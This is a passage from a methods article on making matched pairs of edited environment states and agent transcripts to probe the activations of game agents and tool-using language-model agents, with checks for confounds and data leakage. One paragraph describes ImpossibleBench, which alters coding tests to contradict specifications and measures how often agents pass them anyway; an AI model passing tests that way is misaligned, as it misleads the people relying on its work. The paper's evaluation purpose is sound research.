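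Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 ordinary episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board. But in the main comparison, the raw-board probes received only the square itself or the 3×3 area around it, while the network can combine information from across the board. Some of the gap may therefore come from information about distant walls and targets rather than from a plan. Pairs that change a distant wall but leave the 3×3 area unchanged would make a stricter test, since Sion's 50% limit applies to a probe that receives only that area.

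Bush and colleagues also added and removed walls mid-episode. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route for a box, the decoded plan changed to another route. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the agent may represent some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. These are illustrations from handmade levels, so we can't use them to estimate how often either result occurs.

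They suggest that late edits can work differently in the two directions. If a researcher removes a wall and the probe still decodes the old route, the probe may be accurately decoding a plan that the agent hasn't revised. She can check this by comparing the result with a run in which the wall was absent from the start.

The agent may also need time to revise its plan. In a separate experiment, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the decoded plans got closer to what it later did. After an edit, a researcher could record the activations immediately, then hold both agents still for the same number of steps and record again after each one. This works in Sokoban because nothing else moves, but an Atari game would keep changing while the agent waited.

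Finally, Bush and colleagues tested whether the probe's vectors affect behavior by adding them to the agent's memory and trying to steer it onto a longer route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors. They used 200 levels of each type, but these were 25 designs in eight orientations each, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate designs would.

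### Letting a generative model choose the edit

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) starts with the agent's action instead of a field in the simulator. Given an Atari image, the system generates a similar image in which the agent would act differently. In one Space Invaders example, an enemy disappears, and the agent's action changes from moving left and shooting to moving right.

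An encoder compresses the image into a code, and training removes information about the agent's action from that code. A generator learns to rebuild the image from the code and the agent's action probabilities. To produce a new image, the system keeps the code, shifts the agent's internal representation towards the chosen action, and gives the generator the resulting probabilities. In user studies, these images helped non-experts identify a flawed agent more effectively than similar frames from the real game did.

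These generated images are much less suitable for fitting a probe, because nobody chooses in advance which variable will change. One image might be missing an enemy, while the next might have a barrier in a different place. A generated image also has no underlying simulator state, so a labeling function has nothing to read and the game can't continue from it. Because the system looks for images that change the agent's action, the pairs have the same selection problem as the filtered chess puzzles. The images can still suggest what to test. If enemies keep disappearing from them, the researcher can remove an enemy in the simulator and build proper pairs.

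### Balancing by sampling

Another alternative is to generate many ordinary levels and select equal numbers with each label. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* to study how reinforcement learning changes a language model that accepts images. For FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, they collected 100 images of 4×4 maps for each number of holes from zero to eight. For Sokoban, they collected 100 for each number of boxes from one to seven. Their probes were small two-layer networks that predicted the number of holes or boxes.

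Accuracy in a middle layer of the language model rose during training from 80.6% to a peak of 93.3% for holes, and from 47.9% to 63.6% for boxes. Accuracy at the output of the vision encoder, which processes the image first, stayed roughly flat, at 66–69% for holes and 21–24% for boxes. The test sets were small (180 images for holes and 140 for boxes), so the gains amount to 23 and 22 more correct answers, respectively.

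Balancing the labels means that guessing the most common count gains nothing, but other properties can still predict the count. In the Sokoban set, map size increases with the number of boxes, so a probe could partly succeed by reading map size. A classifier given only the map size would show how much this helps. Zhang and colleagues could also have balanced map size by collecting the same mix of sizes for every count.

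Sampled images are ordinary products of the generator, with no contradictory history and no trace of an edit. But sampling quickly becomes impractical as the number of nuisances grows. Four nuisances with five values each make 625 combinations for every label, and the generator may never produce some of them. Editing controls map size more directly, because removing boxes one at a time from a level with seven gives all seven counts on the same map. The researcher must then decide whether to remove the targets too. Leaving them gives most levels more targets than boxes, which may be unfamiliar to the model, but if she removes them, a probe could rely on the number of targets instead of the number of boxes.

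## Editing records, files and tool outputs for language-model agents

A maze agent receives a picture of its surroundings at every step, whereas a language-model agent that uses tools receives only text, mostly about things it has asked for. If a customer asks a shop's agent where her order is, the agent calls a tool that looks up the order in a database and returns a few lines about it. The model doesn't receive the rest of the database.

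*Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of language-model agents, defines the environment state as the local machine's files and running processes, together with the state of external services. For the shop's agent, that includes the order database, the files it can open, their permissions and any web pages it can visit.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of what private information agents look up, shows how narrow the channel between an agent and its environment can be. The agent has at most six steps. At each step it writes a short Python program, and it can reach a case's data only by calling tools from that program. The agent has the same eight tools in all 1,182 cases, so it can't infer any property of a case from the tool list. The benchmark also logs every call with its arguments and return value, so a researcher can see exactly what text the model received about its environment.

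### Changing the record or the transcript

Suppose an order is packed, and a researcher wants a second version of the run in which it has shipped. She can save a snapshot of the environment before the agent looks up the order, then restore it, change the order's status in the database and let the agent continue. Later tool outputs are then consistent with the change, and the agent chooses every later step itself. But the two runs soon differ in much more than the order's status. If the customer wants a new delivery address, the agent may update the address if the order is packed but apologize if it has shipped, and the conversations have little in common after that.

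Alternatively, she can take a saved transcript, replace one tool output, and run the model over the text without letting it write anything new, which is called *teacher forcing*. Both versions then contain the same steps, but the text after the edit may contradict the new output. The agent still updates the address and the tool still returns "ok", even though the edited output shows that the parcel has left the warehouse.

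| | Change the record and rerun | Replace one output in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps | the agent's own, but soon different | identical |
| Later tool outputs | agree with the edit | may contradict the edit |
| Requires | an environment she can restore | only the saved text |
| Best for | seeing what the agent does next | comparing activations at matching positions |

A snapshot has to cover everything the tools can reach. *Planarian* describes agent software that runs local tools in a container, a sealed-off environment on the host machine, and deletes the container when the task ends. Restoring a container brings back the files in it but not an order database on someone else's server. Benchmarks with a simulated back end avoid this problem. In τ-bench, for example, the agent handles customers' requests by calling tools on a simulated shop.

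In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) use a probe to predict whether the output of one tool call supplies an argument for a later one, as when a customer lookup returns an ID that the order lookup then uses. To test whether the probe depended on the particular IDs, they changed one ID in a tool output in each of 120 τ-bench episodes and let the agent continue. This left 103 pairs with at least two tool calls in both versions. The change hardly affected the distance between the decoded and correct dependencies, with a standardized effect (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.06. They report an effect of 0.87 when they replaced a whole tool response with an empty result.

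That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.87 measures how much the decoded dependencies differed between the edited and unedited runs. By the measure that gave 0.06, the empty response had an effect of 0.00. Also, only 32 of the 120 ID changes affected an ID that a later call would have used.

The paper also describes the ID change in two ways, as swapping in another valid ID from the database and as altering two or three characters. The difference matters in a rerun because a valid ID returns another customer's records, while an altered one probably returns an error message.

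Sun and Kazakov recognized that an agent may change its plan after an edit, which would also change the real dependencies. They therefore repeated the test by teacher forcing on 185 transcripts from a second benchmark, and found effects of 0.018 for a changed value and 0.702 for an empty response. Teacher forcing prevents a new plan, but the edited transcript can contradict itself, because a later call may still use an ID that the edit removed from the earlier output. By the paper's definition, the earlier call then no longer supplies the argument, so a probe that gives the same answer as before is wrong. To change the ID and keep the dependency, the researcher has to change it in both the output and the later call.

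Rewriting every mention keeps a transcript consistent, but the labels may then need to change as well. In one test, the file-lock study *Computation, Not Memory* reversed every visible statement of a file's lock value and asked the model whether the file was locked. For one file, the AUROC of its answers fell from 0.93 to 0.17. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen locked case scores higher than a randomly chosen unlocked one, so 0.5 is chance.) But the study scored these answers against the original lock values, and they would mostly have been right against the values in the rewritten text.

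Reruns also differ without any edit. *Computation, Not Memory* reran the same prompts with the model always picking its most probable next token. The agent issued the same command in 147 to 149 of 150 decisions per condition when it answered directly, but in only 96 to 117 of 150 when it reasoned first, because tiny numerical differences can grow over a long text. Comparisons should therefore include some unedited reruns to measure how much of the divergence comes from the edit.

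### Reading the activations before the agent acts

The best place to record activations is after the changed tool output and before the model writes anything. Up to that point, the two methods can give the model the same input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. She can restore the snapshot, change the record, run the saved tool call and paste the output into the saved transcript. The tool generates the text, so the wording and format are right, and the transcript contains no later steps that could contradict it.

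A probe that reads activations after the agent has written its reasoning could get its answer from that reasoning instead of from the edited record. *Computation, Not Memory* made pairs of prompts that differed only in one file's initial lock value, had the model reason about each version, and then swapped the reasoning between the two versions. Given the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in 43 when it was locked. The action evidently depended much more on the reasoning than on the record.

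*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) avoids this by design. In a preliminary experiment, a language-model agent receives tool text from an environment with a hidden state and answers with a single action token and no written reasoning. The probe reads the activations at that token. Reading them at the previous token would be safer, since the activations at the action token may encode the chosen action.

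An early probe may fail because the model hasn't computed the variable yet. In the file-lock study, background jobs toggle locks without announcing the new value. For locks that had changed an odd number of times since their last written value, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.28 without reasoning and 0.77 with reasoning. If an early probe fails, the researcher can probe again after the reasoning, but should report that result separately and check whether the reasoning contains the answer.

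The rules for choosing pairs should also use no information from after the moment of reading. The first set of pairs in *Computation, Not Memory* was meant to include only histories that never mentioned the chosen file's lock again, but the filter also checked the agent's next reply and command. This reduced the candidates for Qwen3-8B from 765 to 648 and excluded prompts after which the agent had acted on the file. The selection therefore depended partly on the agent's behavior, like the filtering of the chess puzzles. A later set was chosen using only information from before the action.

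Researchers can generate text first and record activations in a separate pass. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) generated tool calls from 18 models with vLLM, which is fast but gave access to only the last layer's activations. It then teacher-forced the saved prompts and responses through a second implementation and recorded activations at every fifth layer. A researcher who already has finished contrastive pairs needs only the second pass.

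### A free test of the pipeline

Nearly all language models used as agents process text from left to right, so the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. Suppose two prompts x and x′ first differ at token k. Then

hₜ(x) = hₜ(x′) for every position t < k, at every layer

If the changed word is token 850, the activations at the first 849 positions must be the same in both runs. Checking this takes little compute, and any difference larger than rounding error is a bug. The chat software may have inserted the current time into the system prompt, or a tool may have listed files in a different order. Left-padding the shorter prompt can also shift positions if the code doesn't correct for it.

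A researcher should find k, the position of the first changed token, by comparing tokens instead of characters. A token can straddle the start of an edit, so the first changed token may begin before the first changed character.

A small numerical discrepancy can come from rounding rather than a bug. Computers can add the same numbers in a different order when prompts have different lengths or run in different batches, which slightly changes the rounded totals. Running one prompt twice, under the same conditions as the pair, shows how large these discrepancies normally are.

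The probe must also pass a version of this test, because Sion's 50% limit applies at every position before the change. If the probe scores above 50% there, the code has probably attached the labels to the wrong runs or read the wrong position.

When a control should have exactly zero effect, an average near zero isn't enough to pass it. In one of Sun and Kazakov's patching experiments, copying the vector from the embedding layer (which represents each token before any processing) had exactly zero effect, as it should if the token is the same in both transcripts. In a second version, they let the copied vector affect later tokens. The average effect in Llama-3.3-70B was then 0.080 at the lowest layer, about the same as the 0.084 and 0.069 at the two higher layers that they count as positive results. They treat the control as passed because the confidence interval for the lowest layer includes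 zero. But copying an identical vector shouldn't change anything in any pair, so either the vectors weren't identical in that version or something else differed between the runs.

The test says nothing about the text after the edit, so it covers more of the prompt when the edit comes late.

### An order that has shipped

Suppose the order tool returns a record in JSON, a text format that lists field names and values. When an order ships, the shop's software changes several fields at once:

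| Field | Packed | Shipped | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | "packed" | "shipped" | this is the edit |
| tracking_number | null | "TX40718263" | issue the number at packing |
| shipped_on | null | "2026-03-04" | leave it out of the tool's output |
| updated_at | "2026-03-03" | "2026-03-04" | add a gift note to both on March 4 |
| items, total, address | same | same | hold fixed |

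If the researcher changes only the order's status to "shipped", the record has no tracking number. The shop's software would never produce such a record, and a probe could learn to detect the contradiction. If she uses the shop's "ship" function, the record is consistent, but a probe can tell the versions apart by whether the tracking number is null.

The last column shows how to avoid both problems in a simulated shop. Many real shops issue a tracking number when they print the label, so a packed order with a tracking number is ordinary. The gift note gives both records the same update date. A researcher who can't change the shop's rules can at least include orders returned to the warehouse, which have tracking numbers but are no longer in transit.

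The dependent fields also change the length of the text. If the tokenizer turns null into one token, the tracking number into eight and the date into six, the shipped record is 12 tokens longer and everything after it moves 12 places. A probe at the end of the prompt might detect the length, and activation patching at a given position would copy the activation for a different word. Even "packed" and "shipped" may have different token counts. For its patching experiments, *Computation, Not Memory* kept a pair only if the prompts had the same number of tokens and differed in exactly one.

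Formatting can also reveal which record was edited. If she loads the shipped record into Python, edits it and saves it, a price of 17.50 may become 17.5 and an accented letter may become an escape code. The untouched packed record would keep the original formatting. Loading and saving both records in the same way prevents this.

Shipping an order changes its status, but it may also lower the stock count, move the order to another position in a list or trigger an email. It also changes what the agent can do, because the shop doesn't allow shipped orders to be cancelled. If the customer has asked to cancel, a probe could succeed by reading the agent's intended next step instead of the shipping status. If she asks what she ordered, the answer is the same in both versions, but the agent may not represent the shipping status because it doesn't need it.

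Earlier outputs also limit which edits are plausible. If the agent looked up the order five steps ago and it was packed, it may have shipped since, but a shipped order can't normally go back to being packed. So the researcher can't balance the two directions as she did with the door. It's simpler to choose episodes where the agent hasn't looked at the order yet.

### Keeping the label off the page

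The order records differ only in the word that gives the label, so a probe that separates them may only be detecting the word "shipped". To test whether a model infers something about its environment, the researcher needs a variable whose value does not appear in any tool output.

Suppose people may edit a file only if their team owns it. One tool returns the team that owns the file, and another returns the requester's team. Each team is either ops or legal, and the latent variable is whether the two match.

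| File's owner | Requester's team | Match? | Answer from the rule "both are ops" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ops | ops | yes | yes |
| ops | legal | no | no |
| legal | ops | no | no |
| legal | legal | yes | no |

Either word alone gives 50% accuracy, because each value of the owner occurs once with a match and once without, and so does each value of the team. A linear rule on the two words can do better, but it can't get more than three of the four right. Let x be 1 if the owner is ops and y be 1 if the team is ops, with 0 for legal. A linear rule computes

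S(x, y) = ax + by + c

and answers "match" if S is above zero. Whatever a, b and c are,

S(1, 1) + S(0, 0) = S(1, 0) + S(0, 1)

because both sides equal a + b + 2c. If the rule were right about all four states, the left side would be positive and the right side would be zero or negative. The ceiling is therefore 75%, which the rule in the last column reaches.

Changing either word flips the label, so the four states form four minimal pairs. The rule "both are ops" gets both members right in two of the pairs, and a probe that uses only the owner gets both right in one. Changing a word from ops to legal removes a match in two pairs and creates one in the other two, so the direction of the edit doesn't predict the label.

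A linear probe that gets all four states right must be using a feature that combines the two words, but that feature could be simpler than permission. In this design, every match repeats a word, and transformers are good at detecting repeated words. To avoid the repetition, the second tool can return the requester's name, and a staff directory earlier in the prompt, identical in all four versions, can list both teams and their members. The model then has to look up the team. The researcher should also fit the probe to an untrained copy of the network, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, since random processing can mix two words in ways that a linear probe can use.

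The researcher has to end each transcript before the agent tries to edit the file, because a "permission denied" reply would reveal the label. She should also vary which lookup comes first. Two versions that differ only in the second lookup are still identical after the first, so the 50% limit on probe accuracy applies until the second result appears.

The file-lock study contains a similar design. A file starts locked or unlocked, and a background job either toggles the lock once or leaves it alone, so the current state depends on both facts. The study built 122 pairs of each kind for Qwen3-8B. Within a pair the opening value differs, so one member is locked at the end and the other isn't. It then counted the pairs in which a classifier gave the locked member the higher score:

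| Classifier | No toggle | One toggle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 8 | 91% | 11% | 51% |
| Probe, layer 20 | 85% | 51% | 68% |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The layer 8 probe mostly follows the opening value, which is out of date after a toggle. The layer 20 probe looks better, but it performs at chance on the toggled pairs. These results show that a probe can fail badly on pairs where the last written value is wrong. Both probes were trained on ordinary episodes, however, and one trained on a balanced set of pairs might still find the current lock state.

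### Pairs from other sources

Few studies have edited an agent's environment to probe the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) observes that earlier probing work on tool-using models has mostly focused on whether the model will call a tool or on detecting failures. Sun and Kazakov's ID changes and the file-lock pairs come closest to the method described here. Other researchers have obtained contrasting pairs without editing the environment, and their methods help show what an edit adds.

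One option is to search saved runs for pairs that already exist. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 66,000 trajectories, each a record of a coding agent's reasoning, commands and tool outputs as it worked on a software issue. They kept pairs of trajectories that addressed different but related issues, started from the same version of the same code, and had reference solutions that changed the same function. They masked the contents of the agents' edit commands, then used a language model to reject pairs with obvious giveaways, such as a large difference in length or only one agent having opened the relevant file. They checked doubtful cases by hand, and about 1,000 pairs remained.

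Xu and colleagues used the pairs to train models to pick the trajectory that supports a given solution, not to probe activations. The pairs would be poorly suited to probing because the agents were solving different issues. Their transcripts differ from the issue description onwards, so the identical-prefix test would cover little more than the instructions. The masking also left file views and test outputs in place, and a view of the file after the edit could reveal the masked code. An advantage of mined trajectories is that every step really happened, but a researcher who can edit the repository could make many closely matched pairs from a single run.

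Researchers can also create the contrast by changing the instruction. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a direction in activation space that represents willingness to drop a task to help someone. Two language models wrote 50 pairs of texts under system prompts to "prioritize human wellbeing" or "prioritize task efficiency". Cadile used 35 pairs to fit the probe and 15 to test it. At the best of five layers, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.00 in each of three models.

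The system prompt names the label, so a probe on text that includes the prompt could just detect that label. Without the prompt, the two texts would still differ in tone, vocabulary and plan, because a model wrote each one to fit its label. Cadile deleted 41 empathy-related words from the test texts, and the AUROC for one of the models stayed at 1.0, but the words about points and efficiency were presumably still there. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure a lack of focus on the task instead of empathy. The near-perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only 15 test pairs and the best layer was selected on those same pairs.

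*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses much tighter pairs, in which the two prompts differ only in the verb of the request, which calls for an action in one and an analysis in the other. The study averaged the difference in activations over 300 such pairs. Adding this average made tool calls more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. The pairs are suitable for steering tool calls, but the verb alone identifies the label, so they can't show that a model has inferred anything about its environment.

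Altered coding tasks are more promising, because the label can depend on two pieces of text. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and measured how often agents passed them anyway. Their *one-off* changes replace one expected value, for instance turning "f(2) should be 4" into "f(2) should be 5". Their *conflicting* changes keep the first line and add the second. One-off changes are better for probing, because they hardly alter the length of the file and the conflict isn't visible from the tests alone.

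Each original task and its one-off variant form a pair, but across many such pairs the altered value might simply look less natural than the original. Editing the specification as well gives the same square as the matching teams:

| Specification | Test expects f(2) to be | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| return n squared | 4 | no |
| return n squared | 5 | yes |
| return n squared plus one | 5 | no |
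| return n squared plus one | 4 | yes |

Neither the specification nor the test alone predicts the label, and the model has to work out f(2) to know whether they agree. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to detect broken tasks before an agent starts work. It also labels tasks by how it altered them, and it uses the originals to count false alarms. Neither study looks at activations, so nobody yet knows whether a probe would find the conflict.

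These labels are reliable only if the alterations are correct. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the alterations, then checked that every altered test failed both with the benchmark's own solution and with the code unchanged. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones did not meet this requirement. They couldn't run the check on their other benchmark because it has no standard solutions. For the square, the researcher needs a correct solution for each specification, and each solution should pass the test for its own specification and fail the test for the other.

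## Checking the pairs, then fitting and scoring the probe

A flaw in the pairs can produce a high score as easily as a real representation can, so it's best to look for flaws before fitting a probe. The audit has six checks. Checking the labels and listing the differences within each pair come first because they need only the states and are easy to repeat after every repair.

### Labels and differences

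The researcher starts by writing a second program that recomputes every label by a different method. If the original finds pinned knights by tracing a line from the king through the knight to an enemy rook, bishop or queen, the second could remove the knight from the board and check whether this exposes the king to attack by another enemy piece. A program that labeled every knight without legal moves as pinned would wrongly include knights that can't move only because another piece is giving check or because friendly pieces occupy every square they could reach. Disagreements between the two programs often come from an unclear definition. She settles the definition, corrects whichever program departs from it, and relabels the whole set.

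Next she lists every property that differs within pairs and counts how often it does. The direction of each difference matters too. Here are invented counts for 200 door pairs:

| Property | Higher with door closed | Higher with door open | Same in both | Accuracy from this property alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 120 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| Legal moves | 0 | 60 | 140 | 65% |
| Goal's column | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

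The last column is how often a rule that compares only this property would pick out the closed-door member of a pair, guessing when the two are equal. If the property is higher with the door closed in a pairs and lower in b pairs, out of N, the rule's accuracy is

½ + |a − b| / 2N

The goal's column differs in half of the pairs, but this is harmless on its own because the differences go both ways. Path length does need repair, and she can either add compensated edits or add pairs in which the path is longer with the door open. If the rules only let a property change in one direction, she has to report that forced change next to the probe's score.

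The list should also include the number of pairs whose inputs are identical. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted probes to a language model's activations on pairs of conversations that differed only in the final reply, one of which a person had preferred. An earlier version of the study kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. This left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs, nearly all because the cut had removed the replies. The probe gave both members of each such pair the same score, and the scoring rule counted the tie as an error. Giving half credit for ties raised the accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the end of the text, where the difference is, would be a better fix than changing the scoring rule.

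### Classifiers that should fail

The third check is to train a classifier on the raw input alone, such as the board encoding, the pixels or the word counts in a prompt. It should be the same kind of classifier as the probe and use the same training and test states. If a linear classifier on the input scores well above 50%, some visible cue predicts the label, and the classifier's largest weights will often show which one. The researcher can then add pairs in which the cue appears with the opposite label. A more flexible classifier may score well even when the pairs have no flaw, because the label of a fully visible board can always be computed from the board. Its score is then a baseline for the probe.

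*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls this kind of score a *floor* and computes it for several published probes. One set of probes uses the activations of Llama-2 models to predict whether a statement is true. To compute the floor, the study trained a classifier on only the wording of the same statements. After training on statements about cities, this classifier scored 35% on negated versions, probably because a negation reverses which wordings are true. On the same test, the published probes scored 75% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The 37% is close to the floor, so it isn't good evidence that the larger model represents truth in some reversed form. In another test, the floor was 50% and the probes scored 96% and 99%, so wording of this kind can't explain their success.

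For the fourth check, she trains a classifier to tell edited states from natural ones, first on the raw inputs and then on the activations. High accuracy means the edits leave a recognizable mark. If half of the edits create a pin and half remove one, a mark shared by all edits doesn't predict the label, but the two kinds of edit may leave different marks. For example, if removing a pin always adds a pawn and creating a pin always removes one, a probe could read the label from the pawns. So she should compare edited and natural states separately for each label. If the classifier succeeds, she can use more kinds of edit, make both members of a pair with the same software, or give the natural member a placebo edit so that both carry a mark.

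The closest published example I of this check comes from text rather than a simulated world.

 

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) gave a language model biographies with one altered year and asked it to split them into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one from memory. A probe for conflicts between text and memory told these two kinds of claim apart with an AUROC of 0.91 at layer 19. But the same probe reached 0.86 at telling whether ordinary claims came from biographies with altered years or from biographies with vague wording. These two versions also came with different instructions. Some of the 0.91 may therefore reflect the version of the text rather than a conflict.

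### Placebo edits and competence

The fifth check uses placebo edits. The researcher runs the labeling program on them to confirm that the label hasn't changed, and lists their side effects as she did for the real edits. Once she has a probe, she compares how much the real and placebo edits change its score. If breaking a pin lowers the score by 3.0 on average and a placebo lowers it by 2.8, the probe mostly detects editing. She can fix this by adding placebo states to the training data with their unchanged labels.

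Yen's study compared an instruction to correct facts with a control instruction of the same length about formatting. When the model was told to correct facts, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the biography in favor of its own knowledge. With the control instruction, 0.3% did, so the instruction's length can't explain the difference.

Finally, she confirms that the model can do a task that depends on the variable. If its choices are close to random, a failed probe is weak evidence about how a competent model represents the world. Sion rejected three language models that made the right choice between two actions only 55% to 61% of the time, before finding one that passed. If a model fails this check, she can use a stronger model or easier states. Dropping every pair that the model gets wrong would bring back the selection problem of the filtered chess puzzles, so it's better to report the probe's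 score separately for right and wrong choices.

### Keeping families together

A *family* is all the variants made from one base situation. Each family should go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data.

If every pair is split between the training and test data, the test accuracy of a probe flexible enough to memorize layouts can fall far below 50%. Suppose one number in a network's activations is about 10 for one maze layout and 40 for another, and closing the door adds 1. The open-door state of the first layout, at 10, is in the training data, and its closed-door partner, at 11, is in the test data. The nearest training example to 11 is 10, which has the opposite label, so the probe will tend to answer "open" and be wrong.

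This happened in two of the studies above. An early version of Kirin's study assigned each member of a pair to the training or test data at random, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. One probe labeled 21.75% of replies correctly, and Kirin published this as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. When the data was split by pair, accuracy was 54.9%. Yen found 24.4% accuracy at one layer when the members of pairs were separated and 56% when they were kept together.

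Other variants leak the right answer instead. If a family includes the closed door with both a red floor and a blue floor, the probe can memorize one and recognize the other. Kirin's second probe used the difference between the two activation vectors in each pair, and the data contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. A probe that learns one copy also gets the other right. Kirin's probe scored 84.5% when the two copies could fall on different sides of the split and 61.5% when they couldn't.

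In Kirin's companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the code checks that no question contributes answers to both sides of the split, and any pair dataset could use the same check. The researcher has to decide which examples count as one family. Rotated copies of a Sokoban level belong together, and so do positions from the same chess game. She should also choose the layer using families she leaves out of the final score.

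Even when pairs are kept together, cross-validated accuracy can be misleading if a nuisance is balanced only across the whole dataset. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example from brain imaging. Each of four runs contains conditions A and B, and A comes first in two of them. The measurement is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for the other, so it depends only on order. If a run in which A came first is held out, A averages (10 + 20 + 20)/3 = 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3, so a classifier learns that higher values mean A. In the held-out run A has the lower value, so the classifier gets both conditions wrong. The same thing happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%.

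With door pairs, the equivalent nuisance might be distance to the goal, if the goal is farther away in the closed-door state in half of the pairs and in the open-door state in the other half. Holding out one pair of each kind together solves the problem by keeping the remaining pairs balanced. Holding out a family that contains all four combinations of door state and goal distance does this automatically.

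Görgen and colleagues recommend running the entire analysis on the nuisance variable, replacing each activation vector with a single number, such as path length, and keeping the splitting, fitting and scoring code unchanged. A result far from 50%, in either direction, indicates a problem. A standard test of averages would miss the problem here, because A and B have the same average over all four runs.

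### What the average difference contains

The simplest way to fit a probe to pairs is to subtract one member's activations from the other's and average the results. Suppose that pair i has a shared background aᵢ, that closing the door adds d, and that the forced changes add fᵢ. Ignoring noise,

open: hᵢ = aᵢ

closed: hᵢ′ = aᵢ + d + fᵢ

difference: hᵢ′ − hᵢ = d + fᵢ

The background cancels in every pair, however large it is. Averaging over all the pairs gives

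w = d + f̄

where f̄ is the average forced change. More pairs reduce the noise but leave f̄ where it is. It disappears only if the forced changes themselves average to zero.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) works out the same algebra for two variables, whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it to be correct. The usual comparison is between correct answers that the model accepts and incorrect ones that it rejects, which gives the sum of the two variables' directions. With all four combinations, averaging the effect of correctness over both judgements removes the judgement direction and the interaction term, leaving only the direction for correctness. A complete set of door and path-length combinations would isolate the door's direction in the same way.

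Some forced changes never occur without the variable, so no such set exists for them, but using several kinds of edit can still reduce their effect. To isolate the edibility of "hot dog", *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the activations for "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" in turn from those for "hot dog", then averages the three differences. All three contain edibility, while anger, smallness and being a pet each appear in only one. If these three unshared parts have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, their average is about 58% (1/√3) as long as each one.

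This suggests a test for the probe: fit it on one way of making the edit and test it on another. Suppose removing a pin changes three numbers in the activations. The network's response to the pin itself is (1, 0, 0). Blocking the pin with a pawn also adds (0, 2, 0), and moving the attacker away adds (0, 0, 2). A probe fitted to the pawn edits has w = (1, 2, 0). Multiplying w by each difference shows how far the edit moves the probe's score:

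| Network | Pawn edits | Attacker edits |
|---|---|---|
| Represents the pin | 5 | 1 |
| Doesn't represent the pin | 4 | 0 |

The two networks are hard to tell apart on the pawn edits, but on the attacker edits the probe responds only if the network represents the pin. That response is much smaller, so noise could hide it, which makes a failure to transfer weaker evidence than a success. Success isn't conclusive either, because every way of freeing a knight gives it more moves, and a probe that detects the knight's mobility will transfer between all of them.

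An edit method can also shift all the scores up or down, which makes a probe's threshold wrong even if the probe still scores the right member of each pair higher. It therefore helps to report both accuracy on single examples and accuracy on pairs. In Kirin's corrected study, the probe correctly labeled 54.9% of single replies and picked the preferred reply in 60.8% of pairs.

### Logistic regression on the same pairs

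Logistic regression uses the spread of the activations as well as their averages. Suppose two activations are (z, z) when the door is open and (1 + z, z) when it is closed, where z is an unrelated property such as the size of the maze. The mean difference is (1, 0), so a probe using that direction scores open doors z and closed doors 1 + z, and it makes many mistakes if z varies widely. Logistic regression can learn the direction (1, −1), which cancels z and scores every open door 0 and every closed door 1.

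Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider this a weakness when the goal is to find the direction in which the network represents something. Closing the door never changes the second number, but moving the activations along (1, −1) does. In their experiments with true and false statements, mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's output when used to edit activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that mean differences were reasonably accurate, though logistic regression did better. So logistic regression is usually the better choice for reading a variable, and the mean difference for editing activations. Neither method removes a forced change that accompanies the label in every pair.

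A third option is to run logistic regression on the differences within pairs. In the example, every difference is (1, 0), so nothing in the training data leads the fit to cancel z. The resulting probe ranks every pair correctly but does badly on single states. In practice the choice may matter little. Kirin's probe trained on differences ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly, against 60.8% for the one trained on single replies.

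A nonlinear network that receives both members of a pair at once should also be scored with them in both orders, because its choice can depend on which comes first. Kirin trained one that picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply always came first, but only 19.2% of the time when it came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy.

### What counts as chance for a pair

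Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the probe is right about both members. Its chance level would be ½ × ½ = 0.25 if the two predictions were independent, but predictions for two nearly identical states rarely are.

Suppose a probe has no information about which member of a pair has the pin. If it gives both the same answer, it gets exactly one right. If it gives different answers, it gets both right half of the time and both wrong the other half. Its expected paired accuracy is therefore q/2, where q is the probability that its two answers differ:

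- If the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, q is ½ and paired chance is 0.25.
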